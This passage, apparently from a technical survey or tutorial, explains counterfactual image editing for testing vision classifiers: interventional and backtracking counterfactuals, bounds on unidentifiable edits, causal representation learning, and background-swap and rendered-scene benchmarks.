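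Following correlations can also spoil a change that ought to happen. A generator may fit the collection of photographs perfectly and still have an internal "weather" setting that determines age as well. If a user switches that setting to rain, the old woman becomes young. Young women carry umbrellas less often in this model, so the probability of an umbrella is only 0.20 instead of 0.78. (Pan and Bareinboim print 0.02, but their equations give 0.20.)

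The theorem can't correct a mistaken causal diagram. In another of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, the edit moves a person from a grocery store to a garden. They treat the grocery bag as a descendant of the place, so they count it as an error when DDS keeps the bag. They reason that people are unlikely to take a grocery bag into a garden, but that only shows a correlation. Perhaps the person went shopping, which explains both the store and the bag. In that case the bag is not a descendant of the place, and the second term requires it to stay.

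### When the smallest edit is the right one

Many people who design minimal edits, including Kaushik and colleagues and Chalupka and colleagues, aim for the smallest edit that makes the intended change. The theorem supports this rule for non-descendants but contradicts it for descendants. For example, a rainy picture without an umbrella is closer to the original than one with an umbrella, but it is the right picture only 22% of the time.

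The smaller edit may still answer a question the tester cares about. Let r be the rendering process, f the model under test, and n and d the values of the non-descendants and descendants in the original picture. Let d* be the values the descendants would have had if X had been x′.

- The direct effect holds the descendants where they were: f(r(x′, d, n)) − f(r(x, d, n)).
- The total effect lets them follow: f(r(x′, d*, n)) − f(r(x, d, n)). If the causal model gives only probabilities for d*, the tester averages over them.

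The total effect is the factor's effect as defined earlier, f(x*) − f(x), with x* written out in terms of the factors. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the woman these invented scores: 0.90 in the sun, 0.85 in the rain without an umbrella, and 0.60 in the rain with an umbrella hiding her head. The direct effect of rain is 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05. Her average score in the rain would be 0.78 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.85, or about 0.65, so the total effect is about −0.25. A tester who adds rain but no umbrella and calls the result "the effect of rain" reports only about a fifth of the total effect.

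A car maker who wants to know how well the detector would work in rain needs the total effect, which includes the effect of the umbrellas pedestrians carry when it rains. An engineer who wants to know whether the detector has trouble with raindrops and dim light needs the direct effect. In hiring, the direct effect of age is the difference in how a model treats two equally experienced applicants because one is older. The total effect also includes the effect of the extra experience that usually comes with age.

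A direct effect always depends on which of a factor's consequences the tester holds fixed. The test of the detector above held only the umbrella fixed, but rain also causes wet ground and soft shadows. Holding every visible consequence fixed would leave the sunny photograph unchanged, so "the direct effect of rain" has no meaning until the tester lists what stays the same.

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, proposed a way to estimate what amounts to a total effect. They set one factor in a causal model of the images, let its descendants change in response, and draw several sets of factor values. An image generator renders each set, starting from the original picture, and they average the classifier's outputs. They criticise methods that alter a single factor and ignore what depends on it. This criticism is fair if the goal is a total effect,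 but someone who wants a direct effect has good reason to alter one factor alone. They also warn against judging a generated image by its pixel distance from the original alone, because changing a factor can rightly change many pixels.

The smallest edit can also be bad advice. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) discusses a popular kind of explanation that finds the smallest change to an applicant's features that would reverse a decision, while keeping all the other features fixed. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone whose income plus half their savings reaches $60,000. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has saved $10,000 would hear that she needs another $5,000 of income. But if she saves 40 cents of each extra dollar, a rise of about $4,170 is enough. If the better-paid job requires an expensive move that reduces her savings, $5,000 may be too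 little. These figures are invented, but the paper makes the same point about income and savings.

### Interventional and backtracking readings

So far, "had this been different" has meant an intervention, but the phrase can be read another way. In a deterministic model, the equations and background conditions together determine everything that happens. If something had happened differently, either an equation would have failed to hold or the background conditions would have been different.

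The interventional reading keeps the background fixed and changes one equation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trace this reading to the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined a "small miracle" that makes the event happen despite its usual causes. Judea Pearl replaced the miracle with the change to an equation. The backtracking reading keeps every equation and changes the background, so a different effect implies a different cause.

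In their firing squad example, a court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B shoot, and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if A had not shot? On the interventional reading, something like a jammed rifle stops A, but the captain still signals, B still shoots, and the prisoner still dies. On the backtracking reading, A still shoots whenever the captain signals, so the captain must not have signaled. That means the court gave no order, B did not shoot, and the prisoner is alive.

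Lewis's framework does not by itself rule out backtracking. A counterfactual is true if it holds in the closest possible worlds, so its truth depends on what counts as close. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that the closest world in such models may differ in the causes of the event as well as in its effects. A modeller can move gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by holding more variables fixed.

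A backtracking question usually has several possible answers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a model with three variables, here called J, K and M, each with its own noise term. J equals its noise, K equals J plus its noise, and M equals J plus K plus its noise. We observe J = 1, K = 2 and M = 2, so the noise terms are 1, 1 and −1. What would J and M have been if K had been 3?

| How K comes to be 3 | J | M |
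|---|---|---|
| An intervention replaces the equation for K | 1 | 3 |
| The noise of K rises from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The noise of J rises from 1 to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both noise terms rise to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The last three rows are three of infinitely many backtracking answers. To choose among them, the modeller must specify how plausible each alternative background is, given the actual one. If J's noise and K's noise are equally free to vary, a rule that favours small changes makes the last row the most likely. If J's noise rarely varies, the answer moves towards the second row. This choice is an extra assumption that generally cannot be settled with ordinary data.

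The two readings can produce visibly different images. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) uses handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to cause higher intensity (brighter digits). Raising the intensity by intervention left the thickness unchanged, and some digits came out thin but very bright, unlike those in the original collection. Raising it by backtracking made the strokes thicker too. Changing the thickness gave the same result under both readings, because thickness has no cause in that model apart from its own noise.

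That agreement depends on their assumption that no two variables share background noise. In Pan and Bareinboim's weather model, rain and age both depend on U₁. To make it rain without breaking an equation, U₁ has to change from 0 to 1, and if nothing else in the background changes, the old woman becomes young. The generator described earlier did this. The result is absurd as an answer to "what if it had rained on her?", but it makes more sense as an answer to "what if this had been one of the rainy pictures in the collection?", because most of those show young women.

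Backtracking also allows a different measure of the "smallest" edit. Kladny and colleagues asked what would have been different if an elderly woman in a photograph had had a beard. They compared a method that counts changed features with one that counts changed noise terms. Both made her a man and kept her age the same. The first kept her hair as it was, since changing it would have counted as another changed feature. The second also made the person balder because old men are often bald, and this required no change to the noise term for baldness.

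### The case for each reading

The interventional reading suits questions about effects because it changes one thing and keeps the background fixed, so any other difference must be a consequence of that change. Under backtracking, other differences may not be consequences of the change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe three models in which two variables always have the same value. In one model the first variable causes the second, in another the second causes the first, and in the third both copy the same background variable. All three models give identical answers to every backtracking question, so those answers cannot show which variable, if either, causes the other.

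Backtracking can change other features along with the one being tested, which is a strong reason to prefer intervention for most minimal-edit tests. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a weather classifier relies on umbrellas. With intervention, she adds an umbrella to a sunny picture and leaves the sky alone. With backtracking, the sky may have to darken too, because rain is a likely explanation of the umbrella. If the classifier then answers "rain", she can't tell whether it responded to the umbrella or the sky.

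Backtracking is better suited to diagnosis, where the question is what must have been different earlier for things to have turned out another way. *Transporting the Past* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the consequences of a manipulation and the conditions under which another event could have happened with the same mechanisms. Ordinary speakers seem to use both readings. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues review, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and most did not backtrack when asked about its effects. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians also backtrack, because they consider only alternatives that could plausibly have happened.

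Another argument for backtracking is that some interventions are hardly possible. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, imagine a fast bus that brakes suddenly, so that Tom falls and injures Jerry. Jerry would have been unhurt if Tom had stood still, but standing still while the bus braked so hard would defy mechanisms that are very difficult to disrupt. The real scenes used to train a generator are unlikely to include anything like it. Hao and colleagues therefore allow some backtracking, to keep the imagined case closer to the data. In this example, the bus might brake more gently.

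For a tester, however, an unusual picture may be useful. If thick digits are nearly always bright, only unusual digits can show whether a classifier relies on thickness or on brightness. But the classifier may react to the strangeness of the picture instead of to either feature. Backtracking lowers that risk by keeping the two features together, but then the test can't show which one the classifier relies on.

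de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, offer a compromise in which the modeller lists the noise terms that may differ and fixes the rest. In the example with J, K and M, allowing only K's noise to differ gives the same answer as the intervention, while allowing only J's noise gives the third row of the table. If only M's noise may differ, K cannot become 3 at all, so there is no answer. With no restriction, M's noise may vary even though it has nothing to do with K, which makes the answer less certain for no good reason.

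A variable can still change when its noise term is held fixed, because its causes can change. de Aguas and Jullum tested their method on census records, using a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For people predicted "no", they let only the noise term for education vary and examined the imagined cases in which the prediction became "yes". In one version of the analysis, education was higher in these cases with an average probability of 0.996. Working hours were also higher with probability 0.766, and occupation was different with probability 0.633. Both changed even though their own noise terms were fixed, because they depend on education in the fitted model.

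## Why images and labels do not determine the correct edit

Someone who knows the structural causal model can use the factorisation theorem to determine the correct edits, but most testers have only photographs with labels for a few features, such as age and gender. Pan and Bareinboim proved in 2024 that labelled photographs almost never determine how a picture would have looked if one factor had been different, and knowing the causal diagram as well is still not enough.

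A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. We can prove that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two models that fit the same data and satisfy the same assumptions but give different values for the quantity.

### Three models of grey hair

In the face collection described earlier, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair, whatever their gender. Suppose a photograph shows a young man without grey hair. How likely is he to have had grey hair if he had been old? Pan and Bareinboim give three models that yield different probabilities. They share the same rendering process and the same equations for age (A) and gender, and differ only in how they produce grey hair (H).

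| Equation for hair | Grey among the young | Grey among the old | This man's chance of grey hair, had he been old |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = U₃ if A = 1, and U₄ if A = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| H = U₃ if U₁ = 1, and U₄ if U₁ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| H = 1 if U₄ = 1, or if A = 1 and U₃ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The first row is the model described earlier, in which this man's current hair is no evidence about his hair in old age.

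In the second model, hair depends on the background variable U₁ instead of age. Since U₁ also determines age, the old people in the collection still have grey hair more often. But setting the man's age doesn't change U₁, so his hair stays the same.

In the third model, U₄ = 1 makes a person grey at any age, while U₃ matters only in old age and equals 1 with probability 0.25 instead of 0.4. An old person is not grey only if U₃ and U₄ are both 0, which has probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so 40% of the old are grey, as before. This man is young and not grey, so his U₄ must be 0. He would therefore be grey in old age only if his U₃ is 1, which has probability 0.25.

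All three models produce the same pictures in the same proportions, so more photographs can't distinguish them. The general proof builds on a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which shows that almost every structural causal model (again, all but a set of measure zero) has another model that matches all its observations but differs on some counterfactual. Pan and Bareinboim give both models the same rendering process and assume that a picture reveals the value of every labelled factor. Models that differ on the counterfactual factors must therefore also differ on the counterfactual pictures.

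The causal diagram rules out the second model, which has no arrow from age to hair and gives them a shared background instead. The other two models both fit the diagram but still give different answers, 0.4 and 0.25.

Unlabelled features can also leave the correct edit undetermined. Suppose half of all people smile in their photographs, at every age. A coin toss might decide who smiles, with heads meaning a smile at any age. Or heads might mean a smile for young people and a straight face for old people. Both versions fit the same photographs and the same diagram. If we make the man older, he keeps his expression in the first version and always changes it in the second. Pan and Bareinboim's proof that the diagram is never enough to determine the whole edited image relies on a feature like this, visible in the image but missing from the labels.

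Nobody would take the reversing coin seriously, but we reject it because of what we know about people, not because of anything in the photographs. The theorem also allows particular features to be identifiable, such as the man's gender, which would certainly have stayed the same.

### The range that data and diagram allow

We can sort an imagined group of 100 young men by whether their hair is grey now and whether it would have been grey if they had been old. We use n for the number whose hair is not grey now but would have been grey if they had been old.

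| | Not grey if old | Grey if old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grey now | 80 − n | n | 80 |
| Grey now | n − 20 | 40 − n | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The row totals come from the photographs of young people. The column totals come from the photographs of old people, and we can apply them to young men only because age and hair have no shared background in the diagram. This means that these men, if old, would have been grey as often as the old people in the collection are. Without that assumption, the column totals are unknown, and the answer could be anything from 0 to 1.

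No cell can be negative, so n is at least 20 and at most 40. The man in the photograph is one of the 80 who are not grey now, so his chance of grey hair lies between 20/80 and 40/80, or 0.25 and 0.5. In symbols, the lower bound is 1 − P(H = 0 | old)/P(H = 0 | young) = 1 − 0.6/0.8, and the upper bound is P(H = 1 | old)/P(H = 0 | young) = 0.4/0.8. (If the first formula gives a negative number, the bound is 0, and if the second gives more than 1, the bound is 1.)

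Knowledge about hair can narrow the range. In the first model n is 32, so 12 of the 100 men are grey now but would not have been grey in old age. This is hard to believe because grey hair rarely regains its colour. If we rule out such men, n must be 20 and the answer is exactly 0.25. Pan and Bareinboim treat 0.4 as the true value, but the third model is more plausible for real hair.

The same calculation applies to the woman in the sunny garden. Photographs, labels for weather, age and umbrellas, and the diagram only narrow her chance of having an umbrella in the rain to between 0.70 and 0.78. The equations give 0.78 because they assume that nobody who carries an umbrella in the sun would carry one in the rain. If everyone who carries one in the sun would also carry one in the rain, the answer is 0.70.

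The column totals show that 40 of the 100 young men would have been grey if old, but not which 40. A tester who ages 100 photographs should therefore count 40 grey heads. An editor can produce that count and still be wrong about individuals, for example by darkening the hair of all 20 men who are grey now and greying 40 of the others. Even if someone could assign people's ages at random, the experiment would give only the totals in the table, because it would never show the same man's hair at both ages.

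### Accepting any editor within the bounds

Since the exact answer cannot be determined, Pan and Bareinboim suggest a weaker standard. The user chooses the features that matter, called the care set. An editor is counterfactually consistent if it reproduces the collection of labelled images and its answers about the care set fall within the bounds.

If the user cares only about age and gender, the editor has to make the man old and keep him a man. If hair matters too, he should turn grey in 25% to 50% of attempts. An editor that changes his age and preserves everything else never turns him grey, so it fails. Developers don't need to compute these bounds when building an editor, because Pan and Bareinboim prove that any generator that reproduces the labelled images and respects the diagram will stay within them.

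They built such a generator from neural networks connected according to the diagram and tested it on coloured digits, some with a blue bar at the top. When someone changes a red 3 with a bar into a 6, the colour should stay and the bar should vanish at least 66% of the time. In four runs their generator stayed within the bounds, while three competing methods did not. One of these relied on correlations and often changed the colour, and another kept the bar.

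Some bounds are too wide to test an editor well. If a red 4 without a bar becomes green, a bar should appear with a probability between 0.12 and 1, so nearly every editor that adds a bar at least occasionally will pass. On real photographs of faces, where 71% of the young people were women and 66% of the old people were men, the paper's generator made people older without changing their gender. The paper shows example pictures but gives no success rates.

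A tester can use the bounds to calculate a range for the effect on a model. In an invented example, a model that rates portraits gives the young man 0.80, an old version without grey hair 0.70, and an old version with grey hair 0.50. If his chance of grey hair is 0.25, his average score as an old man is 0.65. If it is 0.5, the average is 0.60. The effect of age on his score is therefore between −0.15 and −0.20, provided the rest of the picture is right. The bounds don't cover features outside the care set, so if the model also responds to smiles, the tester has to label smiles and include them.

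### Adapting a pretrained generator

The 2024 method needs labels for every feature in the care set, and its generator must be trained from scratch. Pan and Bareinboim's 2025 algorithm avoids much of this labelling and training by using Stable Diffusion XL, an existing text-to-image model, without retraining it. The user supplies a photograph, a short description and the causal diagram. The description must cover the edited factor and a backdoor set, which is enough other factors to account for any correlation between the edited factor and the image that the edited factor doesn't cause. In the weather example, the backdoor set needs to contain only age.

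1. Find a backdoor set in the diagram.
2. Describe the original picture using only the weather and the backdoor set, here a sunny day and an old woman. The umbrella has to stay out of the description, because naming a descendant would fix its value.
3. Recover noise from the photograph by DDPM inversion, as in the earlier comparison. Different attempts recover different noise, which lets the descendants vary.
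4. Generate a new picture from that noise, using a mixture of the old description and one with "rainy" in it. Adjust the mixture at each stage of the noise removal until the weather has changed and the non-descendants have not.

The last step is difficult because the program has no information about which parts of the picture are non-descendants. It compares two changes, one that makes the sunny photograph rainy and one that makes a rainy copy sunny. The rainy copy comes from DDS, the earlier method that adds rain and preserves the rest. If the generator tends to alter the trees whenever the weather changes, it should do so equally in both directions, and subtracting one change from the other removes that tendency.

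The subtraction leaves a nonzero difference for the umbrella because its two changes are unequal. If an old woman has no umbrella, changing sun to rain gives her one with probability 0.78, but changing rain to sun gives her one with probability only 8/28, or about 0.29. Pan and Bareinboim prove that the comparison distinguishes trees from umbrellas in a toy case where every feature has two values.

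If the assumptions hold, the new weather appears, non-descendants stay the same, and descendants change with probabilities within their bounds, even if nobody has labelled them. The guarantee for descendants covers only those that the edited factor causes directly and whose other causes are all non-descendants. An umbrella qualifies, but a wet coat does not, because whether the coat gets wet depends partly on the umbrella.

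The method makes demanding assumptions. It needs a correct diagram, a picture that reveals every factor, and a pretrained model that exactly reproduces the true distribution of images for each combination of weather and age. It is hard to see how a user could check the last requirement for a model trained on an enormous collection of captioned pictures. Even if all three requirements are met, some mixture of the two descriptions must satisfy step 4, and Pan and Bareinboim acknowledge that such a mixture may not exist.

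The measurements come from the coloured digits described earlier, where the bounds on the chance of a thicker bar were 0.73 and 0.82. The generator stayed within these bounds even though it was trained without labels for the bar's width. But the test used a small model trained from scratch and edited only images which that model had generated. The results support the theory but provide little evidence of how well the algorithm works with Stable Diffusion.

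The evidence for Stable Diffusion consists of example pictures. The algorithm put warmer clothes on a person when summer became autumn, and it replaced a skier's equipment with a surfer's when the snow became sea. Other edits failed. In a picture of a rabbit looking at a carrot, the algorithm replaced the carrot with a wolf that was too small. When it turned one of two cats into a rat, the other cat did not chase the rat.

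### Why a generator's settings need not match the world's factors

An image generator makes each picture from a list of internal numbers. In the 2010s many researchers hoped that a generator trained on unlabelled pictures would learn a disentangled code, in which each number controls one factor of the world. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled pictures alone cannot guarantee this.

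Pictures of a disc that vary only in brightness b and size s illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose b and s are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. Then the new settings p = (b + s)/√2 and q = (b − s)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second generator can draw p and q at random, convert them back into brightness and size, and draw the disc. It produces the same pictures as the first generator, equally often. But if a user raises p by 1 while keeping q fixed, brightness and size both rise by about 0.71.

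The theorem extends this beyond bell curves. Any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that each new factor depends on all the original ones and the pictures stay the same. A program given only the pictures can't determine which set of factors matches the world.

That statement is about arbitrary data, and real pictures might have structure that favours the natural code. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that a training method might also happen to settle on that code. Locatello and colleagues checked for this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but there seemed to be no way to identify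 them without labels.

Those generators are long out of date. Today's text-to-image models also learn from captions, which are a form of label, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But captions leave many features unmentioned, and these models can still alter several features when a user asks for one, as the changed woman and garden in the earlier DDPM inversion example show.

### When experiments and paired examples recover the factors

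Much recent work studies what extra data would make it possible to recover the factors, where "recover" usually means something weaker than finding them exactly. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that in the best case each learned number corresponds to one true factor, but the order and scale are unknown. A weaker result matches groups of learned numbers to groups of factors, without separating the factors within a group.

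Intervening on the factors makes them easier to recover, especially when the interventions are strong. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes, whereas a soft one only changes how it responds to them. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) summarises results for data that are a linear mixture of the factors. Suitable hard interventions allow every factor to be recovered up to order and scale, even if nobody knows which factors each intervention changed. With soft interventions, a recovered factor may still be mixed with some of its ancestors, so the one for "umbrella" might also partly represent the weather.

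*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that, in a linear setting, a number of interventions logarithmic in the number of factors is enough, with guarantees for limited data. An intervention may change several factors at once, and the researchers need not know which. It is plausible that so few could be enough, because ten experiments allow 1,024 patterns of "changed" and "unchanged", enough to give each of 1,000 factors its own.

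Other methods need no deliberate interventions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) uses data from several environments, such as photographs from different places, and restricts the rendering process much less. The causal mechanisms must differ enough between environments, while the rendering process must stay the same. Using a different camera in each place would violate the second condition. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that such results always depend on restricting what may change.

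*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovers factors from ordinary observations in a single environment. This doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues, because it assumes that the factors take discrete values, such as yes or no, and that each observed variable depends on only some of them. The second assumption may suit a questionnaire better than a photograph, where the weather can affect almost every pixel.

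Recovering the factors does not solve the grey-hair problem. In that example we had the labels for age, gender and hair from the start, and the range was still 0.25 to 0.5. An exact answer for one person usually requires an assumption about the equations.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) assumes that individuals keep their rank. Someone with greyer hair than 70% of the young would, if old, have greyer hair than 70% of the old. Under this assumption, the 20 of the 100 young men who are grey now are all among the 40 who would be grey in old age. The other 20 must come from the 80 who are not grey now, so the probability that one of those 80 would be grey in old age is 20/80, or 0.25.

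Images have no natural order from lowest to highest, so the method generalises the idea of rank. For each setting of the causes, it looks for the way of turning random noise into images that moves the values least. Under the method's conditions, exactly one such way exists, and it preserves rank in the generalised sense. To edit an image, the method runs this process backwards to find the image's noise, then forwards with the new setting. It also assumes that there is no unobserved confounding, or that the data meet standard criteria for dealing with it. Photographs alone can't confirm that ranks stay the same, because the first and third models of grey hair fit the same photographs and only the third preserves ranks.

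Doubt about the diagram adds to the uncertainty. A tester who isn't sure that age causes grey hair in the collection can't exclude the model that gives 0. To handle such doubt, *CAFE* (2026) trains a network on simulated problems with many different diagrams, and the network then predicts an individual's outcome without needing a diagram. The network's predictions depend on which diagrams and equations the simulated problems contained.

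Paired examples provide the most direct evidence, because they show the same case before and after a factor changes. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a 2022 result in which such pairs, sharing the same noise, recover both the factors and their causal structure, even when the interventions are random and unknown. *Do-JEPA* (2026) uses pairs from a simulator to train a model that predicts the effects of interventions. The model predicted better from pixels than a comparison model with access to the same information. To make an exact pair, the simulator has to save its complete state, run forward once, then restore that state and run again with one thing changed. This is possible with rendered scenes, whose factors are known by construction, but not with a real meadow.

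## Background swaps, lighting and rendered scenes

To put the meadow cow on a beach, a tester can cut it out and paste it onto a beach photograph, render the whole scene, or use an image generator to make the change. Each method introduces its own errors, some of which researchers have measured.

### What pasting leaves unchanged

A cow who had really moved to the beach would look different from the pasted cow in several ways.

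- **Direction of the light.** If the sun was on the cow's left in the meadow and the beach picture has it on the right, the pasted cow is bright on the wrong side.
- **Colour of the light.** Grass reflects green light onto her belly, while sand reflects a warmer and stronger light.
- **Shadows.** Her shadow usually stays behind in the meadow, and nothing on the beach casts a shadow on her.
- **Reflections.** Wet sand would mirror her legs.
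- **Contact with the ground.** Grass may have hidden her hooves, so the cut-out legs end too early. Real hooves would also sink into the sand.
- **Scale and perspective.** One photographer may have looked down from a slope and the other straight ahead, and the cow may be too big for her apparent distance.
- **Camera settings.** The two pictures can differ in exposure, focus and graininess.
- **Pose.** A grazing cow has her head down, but there is nothing to graze on a beach.

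In a counterfactual picture where only the place is changed, the sun should stay where it was in the sky, because the hour and the weather are not effects of the place. The light that the ground reflects should change, and so should the exposure if the camera sets it automatically. The pasted beach background was probably photographed at another hour, so the edited image combines two places and two times of day.

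A tester can't correct the cow's lighting by brightening or tinting the animal evenly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, explain that switching off a lamp darkens a whole room and that nearby objects cast shadows on one another.

Their experiments show how much light can matter by itself. A robot arm learned two tasks by imitating demonstrations filmed under white light. Under that light, it put a plastic pear on a plate in 60% of trials and fitted a square nut onto a peg in 85%. When the same room was physically lit from the side, which cast strong shadows, the arm failed every trial of both tasks and never reached the object. If a model is this sensitive to light, pasting an object into a picture of a new place while keeping the old light on the object can hide much of the new place's effect.

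### The background swaps of 2020

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made a set of background swaps that researchers still use. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. They cut out each object along an outline that a program had traced. To get empty backgrounds, they removed the objects from other photographs and filled each hole with copies of a strip of the surrounding scenery. They then pasted each cut-out object onto a background from the same class (Mixed-Same), a random class (Mixed-Rand) or the next class in a fixed order (Mixed-Next). The test set had 450 images per class.

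These are the accuracies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, after two kinds of training:

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained only on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 11% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues measured the dependence on background as the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 6.0 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 for the other network. They used Mixed-Same as the baseline instead of the original photographs because pasted images can have rough edges and traces of the old background, and both mixed sets share these faults.

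The measured effect of the background's class depends heavily on the baseline. Both networks lose about 20 points of accuracy from the original images to Mixed-Rand. But the network trained on all of ImageNet already loses 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still suggests the right class. Without that control, a tester would have attributed all 20 points to the background's class, which explains at most about six. The rest could come from the cut edges, the mismatched light or the loss of the object's own surroundings.

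Mixed-Same probably doesn't fully remove the effect of mismatched light. A fish cut from one underwater picture roughly matches the light in another, but not the light on a road. If random backgrounds match the object's light less well on average, that mismatch accounts for part of the 6.0 and 14.3 points.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a network trained on their original images needed the background to classify about 35% of them. They counted every image that the network classified correctly in the original and incorrectly in Mixed-Rand. They did not use Mixed-Same as a control for this count, so it includes images that the network got wrong because the object was badly cut out. They also treated a misleading background as equivalent to no background.

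For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background had this effect on 52% of the objects that were not insects.

Training on Mixed-Rand images raised accuracy by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 on Mixed-Next, though it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some of the gain may come from practice with pasted images. But the network was almost equally accurate on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so it had also become less dependent on backgrounds.

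*Inference Dynamics* (2026) still relies on these pictures. It pairs the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of the same object, so that the object's pixels, location and scale stay fixed. It also uses versions with no natural background to check that its results don't depend on one particular background. These comparisons measure how a classifier responds to background pixels, rather than how it would respond if the object were actually in a different place.

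### Rendering an object in its new surroundings

A renderer computes a picture from a description of a scene. The tester can change the place in the description and let the program work out the light, so the change comes before the rendering process instead of after it. Jin and colleagues give a simplified formula for the brightness I of one visible point on an object:

I = ∫ M(ω) λ(ω) (ω · N) dω

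The integral adds up the light from every direction ω in front of the surface. λ(ω) is the light arriving from that direction, and M(ω) is the share that the material sends on to the camera. N is the direction the surface faces, and ω · N makes light count for less when it arrives at a slant. M and N belong to the cow, and λ belongs to the place. A pasted cow keeps the brightness computed with the meadow's λ, whereas a renderer puts in the beach's λ and computes the brightness again. (The simplified formula ignores light that other objects block or reflect. Better renderers trace that light too.)

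*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a testing system built on this principle. It puts a three-dimensional model of an object into a panorama of a real place. The panorama records how much light comes from each direction, so it can both provide the backdrop and light the object, as when a sunset lights a mug in front of it.

They collected 408 of these environments and tested ResNet-18, a small classifier with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. In a first experiment, they rendered objects from 16 classes in 20 of the environments. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. The environment mattered much more for an orange or a lemon than for a tennis ball.

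Leclerc and colleagues then rendered one coffee mug in all 408 environments, from varying angles and distances. The classifier was most accurate in environments with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and least accurate in those with tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". A classifier that relies on context might be expected to show the reverse, since mugs usually appear indoors. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that clutter explains the result. The best backgrounds tended to be plain, and accuracy was lower where the background contained more edges. Some backgrounds also led to specific wrong answers. The classifier's second most common answer was "birdhouse" at a pond and "traffic light" on a pavement, though neither object was in the scene.

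The mug was an odd choice for this experiment, because even on plain white and in an easy pose, the classifier recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. A rendered lemon scored 100% and photographs of lemons 76.0%, so rendering did not make every object harder to recognise. The ranking of environments may differ for a mug that the classifier recognises easily. Each panorama also changed the backdrop and the light together, so although the link with edges suggests that clutter was the problem, the experiment can't rule out that indoor light contributed.

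A follow-up experiment changed only the contents of the mug. Mugs in ImageNet often contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water, from viewpoints that showed the inside. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee.

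To test whether such results hold for real photographs, the researchers built a detailed computer model of a real studio. For each of several objects, they picked five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated these scenes in the studio, using a phone app to line up the camera. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement would have been about 50% if its results on the renderings did not predict its results on the photographs. But all the scenes were in one room and differed in the object's position and orientation, so the 85% doesn't directly confirm the findings about backgrounds.

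Several things remain unrealistic in rendered tests:

- **Materials.** Agreement with the photographs was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill. Scanning an object tends to record the reflections on its surface as if they were part of its colour, so the rendered object carries some of its old surroundings with it.
- **Contact and scale.** A panorama supplies light but no table. In the background experiments, the objects had random positions, orientations and sizes, so nothing made the mug rest on anything.
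- **Nearby light.** A panorama treats all its light as coming from far away, which is wrong for a lamp next to the mug.
- **The camera.** Vanhele, Zoomers and colleagues (2025), in *Cut-and-Splat*, list camera artefacts, along with lighting effects, among the things that are hard to simulate. They also point out that rendering requires an accurate three-dimensional model of the object.

Researchers still use rendered tests. Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, tests large pretrained vision models on images from Unreal Engine, a video game engine. A rendered swap gives the exact counterfactual image for the renderer's world. How far the result applies to photographs depends on how closely the renderer imitates real light and cameras.

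### Separating the background from the lighting

With a renderer, a tester can vary the background and the fit of the lighting separately. The accuracies in this example are invented:

| | Light on the cow fits the scene | Light on the cow doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 90% | 80% |
| New background | 75% | 60% |

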